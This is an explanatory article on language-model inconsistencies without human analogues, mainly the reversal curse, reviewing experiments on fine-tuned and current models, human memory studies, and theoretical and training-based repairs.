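# Language model inconsistencies with no human analogue

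## What counts as an inconsistency with no human analogue?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and generate more of it. Their answers are not always consistent. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A model used for forecasting might also give a 50% probability that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a 70% probability that it will not, though the two should add up to 100%.

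People also contradict themselves, but an inconsistency has no human analogue if people, under a comparable test, do not show the same failure in the same direction. Whether a given failure meets this definition is an empirical question, and answering it takes some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer. For example, people who know who Tom Cruise's mother is may all seem able to say who her son is. Berglund and colleagues open with a claim of this kind about people, but they ran no experiment on people to support it.

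### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers build a language model mainly by training it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each point in the training text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that define it) to raise the probability of the token that actually follows.

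Most of these models are transformers, neural networks in which a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one token use information from other tokens. In the standard design, it can use only earlier tokens, since otherwise the network could copy the next token instead of predicting it. Because of this restriction, the training sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains the model to produce the mother's name from the son's, but not the son's name from the mother's.

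After this first large training run, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This stage includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good replies, and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. Fine-tuning means further training of a model on a smaller set of examples. Researchers like it because they can train a model on invented facts and know exactly what the training examples did and didn't include about them.

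A language model can draw a fact from its weights, where training stored it, or from its prompt. The GPT-3 models (2020) that Berglund and colleagues tested could infer "B is A" from "A is B" almost without error when the statement was in the prompt, but not when they had learned it in fine-tuning. Their failure after fine-tuning therefore does not reflect a general inability to reverse statements.

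A model can encode a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when prompted with the text that preceded it in the original source. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning tokens (text a model generates to work through a problem before answering) they failed to recall 25–33% of them. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

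Then there is the answer itself. The network's raw output is a score *z* for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token.

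An experimenter can read the text a model generates or look at the probabilities it assigns, and the two may disagree. A model may generate the wrong name while still giving the right one a much higher probability than a random name, which would be a sign of partial knowledge. Berglund and colleagues checked for this because a wrong answer in the text would not have shown whether the model had learned anything in the reverse direction.

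### Inconsistency, error and noise

Two or more answers from one model are inconsistent if they cannot all be right, whatever the truth is. Wrong answers can still be consistent, as when a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and, when asked which country has Sydney as its capital, says Australia.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) consider questions related by some *P* whose true answers must be related by some *Q*. If a model's answers break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, and this can be established without knowing which. For example, a model forecasting the 2026 football World Cup that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Sometimes any two answers are compatible but three together are not. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with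 Logical Reasoning*, recount that Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but no when asked whether a magpie has wings.

The Tom Cruise example fits this definition imperfectly. A model that names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother but answers "I don't know" when asked who her son is has not contradicted itself. Naming another man isn't necessarily a contradiction either, since he could be Cruise's brother. The model is inconsistent in its access to the fact, which it can retrieve when asked about Cruise but not when asked about Pfeiffer. Denying that Cruise is her son would be an inconsistency in the strict sense.

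Noise is a separate matter. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two models, judging other models' answers, changed their verdicts when given the same prompt again. At a temperature of 1, the rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini (2024) and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini (2025). At a temperature of 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The remaining changes probably come from hardware rounding and from how providers batch requests.

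If the forecaster's answers to a single question vary between 30% and 50%, then the pair of 50% and 70% may be due to random sampling. The usual remedy is to ask each question many times. Calderon and colleagues took eight responses to each question and gave credit only when more than half of the gradable ones were correct. A contradiction that persists across repeated samples comes from the model rather than from chance.

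Some contradictions survive even in a highly skilled system, though large ones are rare. Fluri and colleagues ran Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, in a deterministic setting. They looked at positions with only one legal move. Playing a forced move cannot change who is winning, so the engine's evaluation should stay the same. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), it shifted by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of 400,000 positions and by more than 0.5 in about one position in 10,000.

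### Two possible sources

A language model's contradictions may come from the text it was trained on. People write things that contradict each other, and a model that learns to predict their writing will learn to do the same. Cheng and colleagues observe that human writing mostly shows quick, reflexive thinking and contains little that resembles a proof.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible. For example, calling a mental illness the same as a physical illness is different from calling a physical illness the same as a mental one, although "the same as" looks symmetric. A model that doesn't reverse such sentences has learned something true about language. The point is fair, but it does little to explain the Tom Cruise case, because if a woman is his mother, he must be her son. The paper acknowledges that one might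 reasonably expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible.

The other possibility is that the contradictions come from the model's own construction: its architecture, its training objective, or the limited computation it can spend on an answer. The chess engine Leela learned from games against itself, so it had no human contradictions to imitate. Limited computation clearly contributed to its failures, because their number dropped by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 when Fluri and colleagues let it search eight times as many positions.

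*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument from construction about language models. Autoregression means next-token prediction. The paper proposes predicting a system's failures from the task that shaped it, much as a biologist would expect a bird that lives on buried seeds to have a good memory for places. A language model's task was to predict Internet text, so we should expect it to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant.

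The reasoning runs through Bayes' rule. Finding the likeliest output for an input means maximising

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a simple cipher only one output fits the input, so the second factor should make no difference. But a trained network estimates the first factor imperfectly. Several candidates stay in play, and the second factor tips the balance towards whichever is more common. (The argument does not require the network to carry out this calculation. It describes the problem, not the machinery.)

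The experiments supported this argument. When decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, GPT-4 was 51% accurate if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% accurate if it was an unlikely one. Its mistakes also tended toward likelier wording. In an example from the version published in 2024, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the correct answer had names being "chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 replaced "chanted" with "changed". That version covered five models, and all five were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer in web text.

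Strictly speaking, these findings are about error. They bear on inconsistency because if a model's accuracy depends on an irrelevant feature, changing that feature will produce conflicting answers. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 multiplied 285 by 796 and got 226,860, but it got 226,620 when the same numbers were spelled out in capital letters, so at least one answer must be wrong.

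The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the argument holds for a model trained to reason, OpenAI's o1-preview. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed, but it reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with the letter *i*. These figures are now two years old and are weak evidence of how often current models fail, but they show that training a model to reason can shrink an effect of this kind without removing it.

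"Embers" has two limits. It sets post-training aside, on the conjecture that the much longer prediction phase matters more. That was reasonable in 2023 but is less safe for models that have since gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning. It also does not separate the effect of the training text, which determines how common a sentence is, from the effect of the objective, which pulls the model towards common sentences. Separating the two takes a different kind of experiment.

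### Three tests

Three questions can be put to any failure that someone describes as having no human analogue.

1. *Shared failure:* do people fail too, when they get a comparable task?
2. *Direction:* if they do, do they fail in the same direction?
3. *Retraining:* does the failure go away if one changes the architecture or the training objective and keeps the text?

The shared-failure test is hard to apply. McCoy and colleagues concede that they cannot make strong claims that models are unlike people without testing people on the same material. They suspect that people share most of these weaknesses to a lesser degree. People often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as meaning that the daughter got the candle, which is similar to turning "chanted" into "changed". So the size of an effect matters as well as its existence. The conditions also have to match. A model asked two questions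 in separate conversations has no record of its first answer, while a person asked both within five minutes can remember the first answer and make the second agree with it. A fair comparison would put the questions to different people, or leave a long gap between the questions.

The direction of an inconsistency matters because the same label can cover opposite biases. Suppose people tend to favour the first option in a list and a model favours the last. Both are sensitive to order, but we could not have predicted the model's preference from people's. Likewise, if people's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to 80%, they would be incoherent, but not in the same way as a forecaster whose probabilities add up to 120%, so they would not be an analogue.

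Few experiments exactly meet the terms of the retraining test, which holds the training text fixed. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) comes close. In controlled experiments on artificial data, it traced reversal failures to the left-to-right order of training rather than to a misunderstanding of inverse relations. Accuracy in the two directions became nearly equal once the training data showed both orders, but that remedy changes the text. The paper also cites evidence that diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens in no fixed order, suffer less from reversal failures. This comparison is closer to the retraining test, provided both kinds of model learned from the same text. Changing the architecture alone may not be enough. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that quite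 different models develop in much the same way, so a failure that persists in a new architecture may still come from the training objective.

The tests can give different results because only the shared failure and direction tests concern behaviour, and they alone decide whether a human analogue exists. The retraining test concerns the cause. For example, a model and a person might both have more trouble retrieving a fact backwards. If training with a new objective fixed the problem in the model, the failure would have a human analogue but a nonhuman cause.

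An inconsistency can also come from human text even though no individual person shows it. A model learns from millions of writers who disagree with one another, so it may take one answer from one group and the next from another, and contradict itself. Changing the architecture would not help, because the conflict is in the text.

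## Does a model that has learned "A is B" also know that "B is A"?

A model trained only on "A is B" often fails to retrieve "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues tested for it with invented facts, because a real fact may appear in the training text in both orders, making it seem that the model reversed it.

### Training on invented facts

In their first experiment, they had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, and paired them at random. Thirty of the resulting facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty always put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A further thirty facts appeared in both orders, so that a model could learn that such sentences can be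 reversed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on all the facts and then questioned them in wordings absent from the training data.

When the question followed the order of training, GPT-3-175B, the largest model, produced the right name 96.7% of the time after description-first training and the right description 50.0% of the time after name-first training. Scoring required an exact match, which is harder with a long description than with a name. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.1% after description-first training and 0.0% after name-first training.

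The models' probabilities showed no sign of partial knowledge either. Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name in 12 fine-tuning runs across four model sizes. No run showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 of the 12 the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. They also varied the training settings, switched to a Llama-1 model and used about ten times as many documents, but accuracy in the reversed direction stayed at or near zero.

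The failure extends beyond facts about people. In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned Llama-1 models (2023) on 1,100 instructions, each pairing a question with a prescribed answer. Some models saw instructions that put the question first (answer this question with that answer), while others saw instructions that put the answer first (give this answer when you see that question). The researchers then gave the models the questions alone, excluding those that had a worked example in the training data. Models trained with the question first gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 7% for models trained with the answer first. Even those few correct answers were probably chance, because a model that gives any trained answer on the right topic will occasionally give the right one.

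With the statement in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 model, 500 times smaller than the largest, could reverse it almost every time.

"B is A" follows from "A is B" only if B refers to exactly one individual. The researchers intended each description in the first experiment to fit exactly one person, so the objection that sentences in natural language can rarely be reversed is weak here.

Even a sentence that isn't true in reverse carries some information in both directions. If Ann is Bob's mother, then "Bob is Ann's mother" is false, but a text about Bob is still more likely to mention Ann than to mention a stranger. A good predictor of text should therefore raise the probability of Ann's name at least a little after Bob's. The fine-tuned models did not do even that, so the probability test is the hardest of the paper's results to explain away.

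Fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents is a poor approximation of pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models from scratch on invented biographies that gave a person's name, then details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They also fine-tuned the models on questions about some of these people and tested them on the rest, so the models had practised the type of question. The models still identified people from their details with virtually 0% accuracy, regardless of model size or training method, unless the biographies put the details before the name.

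Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Berglund and colleagues, found the same asymmetry in models of up to 52 billion parameters that had learned from ordinary text. They used influence functions, which estimate how much adding a training document would change a model's output. For a prompt containing A and an answer B, documents that mention A before B had far more influence than documents with the reverse order, which seemed to help only by making the words of B more likely in general. Similarly, when the task was to translate English into Mandarin, documents with the Mandarin first had much less influence. The models are private and the method relies on approximations, but the method does not share the weaknesses of fine-tuning on invented facts.

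### Facts about real people

The Tom Cruise example comes from the remaining experiment by Berglund and colleagues, which involved no fine-tuning. They asked GPT-4 (2023) to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of these parents, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time.

The two percentages have different denominators, since the second counts only parents whom GPT-4 had already named. The scoring was lenient in the reverse direction. Because a parent may have several children, the researchers asked each question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once.

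This is weaker evidence than the first experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. Writing that mentions both Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, is usually about him. The reversal curse would predict GPT-4's failure if the training text rarely put the parent first, but the researchers could not check whether that was so. GPT-4 may also have failed because OpenAI trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without any such training showed the same gap. Sources also refer to Cruise's mother by different names, and one of the researchers later agreed that the example was a poor choice.

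Newer evidence supports the idea that the gap depends on the training text. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) took parents and children from the database Wikidata and measured how well small open models could pick out the right pairing, using sentences that ran either from child to parent or from parent to child. After correcting for how common each name was, they found that the models did better when the sentence ran from the better-known person to the other, whether that person was the parent or the child. This is what one would expect if writers usually start from the famous person.

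Allen-Zhu and Li found similar gaps in GPT-4 on other material. It gave the birth date of 99% of the celebrities they asked about, but identified only 42% from a birth date, a city and an occupation. Most people would also do badly at this, so it is a poor way to compare GPT-4 with humans. Their test on famous Chinese poems is a better comparison. GPT-4 supplied the next line 66.5% of the time and the previous line 7.3% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that many Chinese high-school graduates would find this easy, but they report no results from any.

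### Models from 2025 and 2026

Current models do much better on such questions, even without searching the web. Calderon and colleagues compared direct questions, whose answer comes second in the Wikipedia text, with reverse questions, whose answer comes first. For example, Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, so the direct question is where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Without reasoning tokens, GPT-5 (2025) recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

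The fall from GPT-4's gap to GPT-5's doesn't measure progress, because the questions differ. Many facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere in the opposite order, and a model that has learned both orders can answer without reversing anything. The failure persists when researchers control the training. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a test with 100 randomly matched pairs of real-life names. After training in one direction only, accuracy in the other stayed at zero, though a change to the training examples raised it to nearly 50%. Seo and Lim found that small models named the right child less than 3% of the time when their training had included no parent-to-child answers.

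Models do far better on reverse questions when given a list of options. Calderon and colleagues found that, in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones and were easier for nine of the 13 models. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

But a simpler explanation is that a list of options puts the missing name in the prompt, so the model can start from each name and recall forwards. It can pick out Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son from four men if it knows who each man's mother is. Seo and Lim used this idea to build a method that gave models lists of 64 possible children and scored each child by how strongly the model predicted the parent's name from the child's. The best-scoring name was correct for 88% of the parents when the wrong names on the list were chosen at random.

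*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also gives evidence for this explanation. In one experiment, six open models were fine-tuned on the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. After name-first training, the models could almost never produce a name from a description, but they picked the right name from four options 65–78% of the time. After description-first training, they produced the right name from a description 85–94% of the time, but when the same question came with four options, they scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B scored 86% without the options and 31% with them.

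Someone who can name the composer of a symphony unaided can presumably also pick the name from a list. Lin and colleagues found that the models usually began their recall from the names, even when starting from the description would have worked better. If so, success on a reverse multiple-choice question shows only that a model has learned the fact forwards.

### Do people reverse what they learn?

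None of these experiments included people. *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) taught people and models the same invented ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by skill at chess, and asked them the same questions. Learners saw only pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and each pair always appeared in the same order. They marked statements such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Presley" as true or false, and found out after each answer whether they were right.

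The test covered every pair in both orders. Some statements reversed what the learners had seen. For example, someone who had learned that Lincoln is better than Presley had to judge whether Presley is worse than Lincoln. Other statements compared people further apart in the ranking, which required combining several facts. Half of the rankings placed Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and the other half placed him below.

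Han and McClelland recruited 72 people online and analysed the 54 who reached 80% accuracy on the learning items. These people averaged 90% on the test when Einstein outranked Presley and 86% when he did not, and did well on every type of item. Three models from 2024, with 67 to 70 billion parameters, averaged 79% and 73% respectively after fine-tuning. The models had learned the original statements perfectly but performed at chance on reversed ones.

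Many participants did more than memorise sentences. Of the 54, 29 reported having an explicit ranking in mind while they learned, and 37 during the test. People with a ranking answered faster and were about 10 points more accurate than the rest. The accuracy gap was clearest on comparisons that skipped over one or two people. Participants without a ranking could still reverse a statement, but they took longer to do so than to repeat one they had practised, so reversal is somewhat harder for people as well.

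The models did better when the learning items were in the prompt, though still not as well as humans. When they compared two people with one or two others ranked between them, their accuracy still depended on whether Einstein outranked Presley. Llama 3.1 70B made almost no mistakes when the prompt included a ready-made ranking, so its earlier errors came from failing to build the ranking itself.

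Leaving out 18 of the 72 recruits may have raised the human scores. The exclusion is reasonable in principle, since nobody can reverse a fact they never learned. But building a ranking probably helps with both learning and reversal, so the cut-off may have favoured people who were good at both. If all 18 had stayed in and guessed at random, average human accuracy would have dropped from about 88% to about 79%. That matches the models' better overall score, but people would still have been well above chance on reversed statements.

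People also had more opportunity to think, because they answered at their own pace and could rehearse the facts between questions or work out a reversal during the test. Han and McClelland let models reason before answering when the facts were in the prompt, but report no results with reasoning for the fine-tuned models. Given how much reasoning helped GPT-5, the extra opportunity to think could explain part of the difference.

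They also used only one fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Berglund and colleagues updated all the weights of a Llama-1 model and got the same failure. The tiny training set, which had no paraphrases, may matter more. The task also goes slightly beyond reversing "A is B", because the learner must turn "better" into "worse".

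### Backward recall of word pairs

In a simpler test, psychologists have people study pairs of words and then recall one word from the other. In Kahana (2002), *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, 15 students read pairs of nouns aloud from left to right. They recalled 56.9% of the words when given the first of the pair and 56.5% when given the second. Earlier studies had mostly found the same. If human memory worked like a fine-tuned model, people would recall the second word from the first but fail in the opposite direction.

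Equal averages could mean that people store a pair as a single two-way link, but Wolford argued in 1971 that people might instead store two separate links, one for each direction, that are equally strong on average. People would then learn each direction separately, as models do, but unlike models they would learn both from the same experience. Kahana tested this by asking about each pair twice. If the links were separate, success in one direction should only weakly predict success in the other. Instead, it predicted success in the other direction about as well as it predicted success on a second test in the same direction.

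Later work found that practice in one direction may not help recall in the other when the paired items are related in meaning, as the parts of a fact are. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested people repeatedly, in alternating directions, on unrelated pairs such as "baker–mountain" and related pairs such as "hunter–forest". Recall of unrelated pairs improved with every test, but recall of related pairs improved only when the same direction was repeated, so practice from "hunter" to "forest" did not help people get from "forest" to "hunter". Among these studies, this is the closest human parallel to the reversal curse, although people's backward recall did not start at zero, whereas the fine-tuned models' did.

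Rehearsal may explain some of the difference. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the paper with Berglund and colleagues, said in an online discussion of it that people seem to have a reversal curse too, but a milder one because of the way they learn facts. He guessed that people learn a fact in one direction and then supply the other themselves, as when someone learning Spanish repeats "casa, house, casa, house", though he called this highly speculative. Few people can recite a poem backwards, presumably because they never practise doing so.

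Some of the evidence fits. Kahana's students knew they might be tested in either direction, which gave them a reason to rehearse both. He also describes a 1970 experiment by Wollen, Fox and Lowry, in which people read pairs aloud at one per second, leaving little time for rehearsal. Partway through learning, those tested forwards remembered more than those tested backwards. But when studies of word pairs have found such differences, they have typically been smaller than 10%, and many had more to do with the words themselves than with which word in the pair came first.

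None of these studies gave people the task on which GPT-3 scored zero. In a human version, people would read each stranger's name followed by a description, with little chance to rehearse, and later try to produce the name from the description. If Evans is right, they would do worse in this untrained direction, but the word-pair results suggest that they would still get many of the names.

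## What causes the reversal curse, and do the repairs remove it?

Even a very small model can produce the reversal curse. Suppose a model only has to predict which of four names, Ann, Bob, Cleo or Dan, follows the current one. The model is a table of scores, W, with a column for each current name and a row for each possible next name. It predicts by applying softmax to the current name's column. All scores start at zero, so every name starts with a probability of 25%.

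Now train the model on a single sequence, "Ann, then Bob", which could stand for "Ann's husband is Bob". The loss is −log p(Bob | Ann), and it depends only on the scores in Ann's column. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes only that column:

ΔW(next, Ann) = η × (target − p)

Here the target is 1 for Bob and 0 for everyone else, and p is the model's current probability for each name. With η = 1, one step gives this table:

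| Next name | After Ann | After Bob | After Cleo | After Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of Bob after Ann has risen from 25% to 48%, and after ten steps it reaches 92%. A reverse query starts from Bob, so it uses Bob's column. That column is still all zeros, so Ann is no more likely than Cleo or Dan. Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3, where the right name was no more likely than a random one.

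Training on another couple in both orders doesn't help, because "Cleo, then Dan" and "Dan, then Cleo" change Cleo's and Dan's columns but not Bob's. This may be why the thirty facts that Berglund and colleagues presented in both orders did not teach GPT-3 to reverse the rest.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for a model that represents each token by a random vector, so facts can overlap a little. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the reverse query stays high, even when all the other pairs appear in both orders. A loss function that treated both orders alike would avoid this, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained with it on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John".

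### From the table to a transformer

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* extends the argument to a simplified one-layer transformer. The model takes a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and stores facts in the product of two trained matrices. Gradient descent on such a product tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is low when the matrix has a simple structure). The paper proves that if the training data contain only wife-to-husband facts, the weights that would lead from husbands to wives stay at zero, so the model gives every wife the same score when asked who Bob's wife is.

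The paper's remedy, the identity bridge, is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which contain no information about who is married to whom. In the four-name table they would be useless, since they would raise Bob's own score in Bob's column and lower the other three equally. In a product of matrices they can make a difference, as the case of a single couple shows:

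| | From Alice | From Bob |
|---|---|---|
| To Alice | 1 | *x* |
| To Bob | 1 | 1 |

The 1 at the bottom left represents the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, and the 1s on the diagonal come from the identity sentences. No training example determines *x*, the reverse fact. For *x* between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is √(5 − 2*x* + *x*²), which falls from about 2.24 at *x* = 0 to its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1. The simplest matrix that fits the data therefore includes the reverse fact. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal can be zero and the norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest at *x* = 0, so the simplest matrix leaves out the reverse fact.

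Real models follow this theory only partly. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B (2024), the plain identity sentences failed. When asked for Bob's wife, the model ended up answering "Bob" about 60% of the time. The success rate of nearly 50% came from rewording the identity sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and including six copies of each forward fact. This rewording gives more help than the theory requires, because it trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, though the question never names Bob. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers and about 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina".

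Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found an even sharper effect of this kind. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers from scratch on artificial facts, some in both directions and some in only one. When each entity had its own token, the models learned to supply the missing directions, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (1 means the right answer always comes first). When each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0% at every depth tested.

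So a left-to-right transformer can learn to reverse facts, even though the four-name table can't. In the table, the entries for Bob as a question are unrelated to the entries for Bob as an answer. The successful transformers used the same learned vector to represent Bob in a question and to score Bob as an answer, so training on "Ann, then Bob" also changed how they represented Bob in a question. When a name is several tokens long, a network has to combine those tokens in its lower layers to read the name, and prepare to write them in its upper layers to give the name as an answer. Wang and Sun conjecture that the network never connects these two representations of Bob.

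They suspect a second problem as well, which is that people with similar names share weights. Suppose two names produce activations α and β in some layer, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients for the two people. One training step then changes the representation of the first person by

−η (‖α‖² *g*₁ + (α·β) *g*₂)

The second term is interference from the other person, and it disappears only if the activations don't overlap.

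To test both ideas, Wang and Sun had the network predict an entity's internal representation instead of the tokens of its name. The network then learned to reverse many facts, but it did worse when it was deeper or when more entities shared each name token. Adding a memory layer that gives each name a nearly separate slot improved the results considerably, but did not help a model that still predicted tokens. These results are good evidence for the diagnosis, but the design is less useful as a repair because it requires knowing in advance where the network represents each entity and that every name belongs to exactly one entity.

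### Training on reversed text

A more direct repair is to train on the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse, without changing the architecture or the next-token objective. In the four-name example, the reversed copy is "Bob, then Ann", which fills in Bob's column.

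Whether training on reversed text helps depends heavily on how the text is reversed. Reversing it word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which trains the model to write the name backwards and is little use for answering a question in normal English. Golovneva and colleagues therefore tried keeping the words of each name in order, and also tried cutting the text into random segments and reversing only their order. On an artificial task with five-word names, accuracy in the untrained direction was 0% with ordinary training, 2% with word-by-word reversal and 100% with names kept intact. Random segments also reached 100%, but only when they could be long enough to hold a whole name.

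Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B (2023) on fictitious celebrities gave similar results. After training on sentences that put the name first, the model's accuracy at producing the name from the description rose from 0% to 90% when the reversal kept names intact, and to 99% when it kept random segments intact. After training on sentences that put the description first, the model had to produce the whole description from the name. Keeping names intact barely helped (6%), while keeping random segments intact raised accuracy to 70%. The model's recall in reverse thus depends on which pieces of text the reversal keeps intact.

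It also depends on what comes before those pieces. In a test with invented biographies, models trained on reversed text identified a person from six details 99% of the time, but almost never from a birth date alone. The reversed biographies put the name after all the other details, so the models learned to predict it from the details together and not from each one separately.

Fine-tuning on short invented facts is an easy case, so Golovneva and colleagues also trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. One model read 2 trillion tokens in the normal direction, and another read 1 trillion tokens in both directions. When given a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, with ten attempts per question, the normal model named the celebrity 3.9% of the time and the model trained in both directions 10.4%. Both figures are low because small models know few such facts. With equal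 computing power, the repair slightly lowered the average score on nine standard benchmarks, from 49.4% to 47.6%. The repair did not lower the average with equal text, since a model that read the same 1 trillion tokens only forwards scored 47.5%.

### Filling in blanks

One can also leave the text alone and change what the model has to predict. The probability of a pair can take two forms, which are equal by the rules of probability:

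p(A, B) = p(A) × p(B | A) = p(B) × p(A | B)

If A always comes first in the text, next-token prediction trains a model on the factors p(A) and p(B | A), but nothing makes its estimate of p(A | B) agree with them. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Factorization Curse* that the reversal curse is one instance of this more general problem. A masked objective avoids the problem by training the model to restore hidden tokens from the text on both sides. If "Ann" is hidden in "Ann's husband is Bob", the model learns to predict Ann from Bob, although Ann comes first.

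The cleanest comparison uses GLM, a family of models from 2022 that can learn either by next-token prediction or by filling in blanks. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two GLM models with each objective, using text about the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues in which the name always came first. When given the description and asked for the name, both models scored 0% after training with next-token prediction, but the smaller scored 88% and the larger 74% after training with blank filling. The text and the starting weights were the same, so this comes close to a proper retraining test. However, blank filling also lets the model attend to later tokens, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective.

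Kitouni and colleagues used a different architecture for each objective, but they report consistent results with a single architecture. On artificial pairs, a model trained with a fixed share of tokens hidden got only about 22% right in either direction, while one trained with a share drawn at random for each example got 100% in both. They explain that a fixed share may never hide the whole of a long name, so the model never practises producing it from the rest of the sentence. The model trained with random shares also learned not to reverse relations that only hold one way. The benefit was much smaller on real Wikipedia text, where small models trained from scratch answered 7.9% of backward questions correctly with random shares and 4.3% with next-token prediction. On forward questions, random shares did slightly worse, at 11% compared with 14%.

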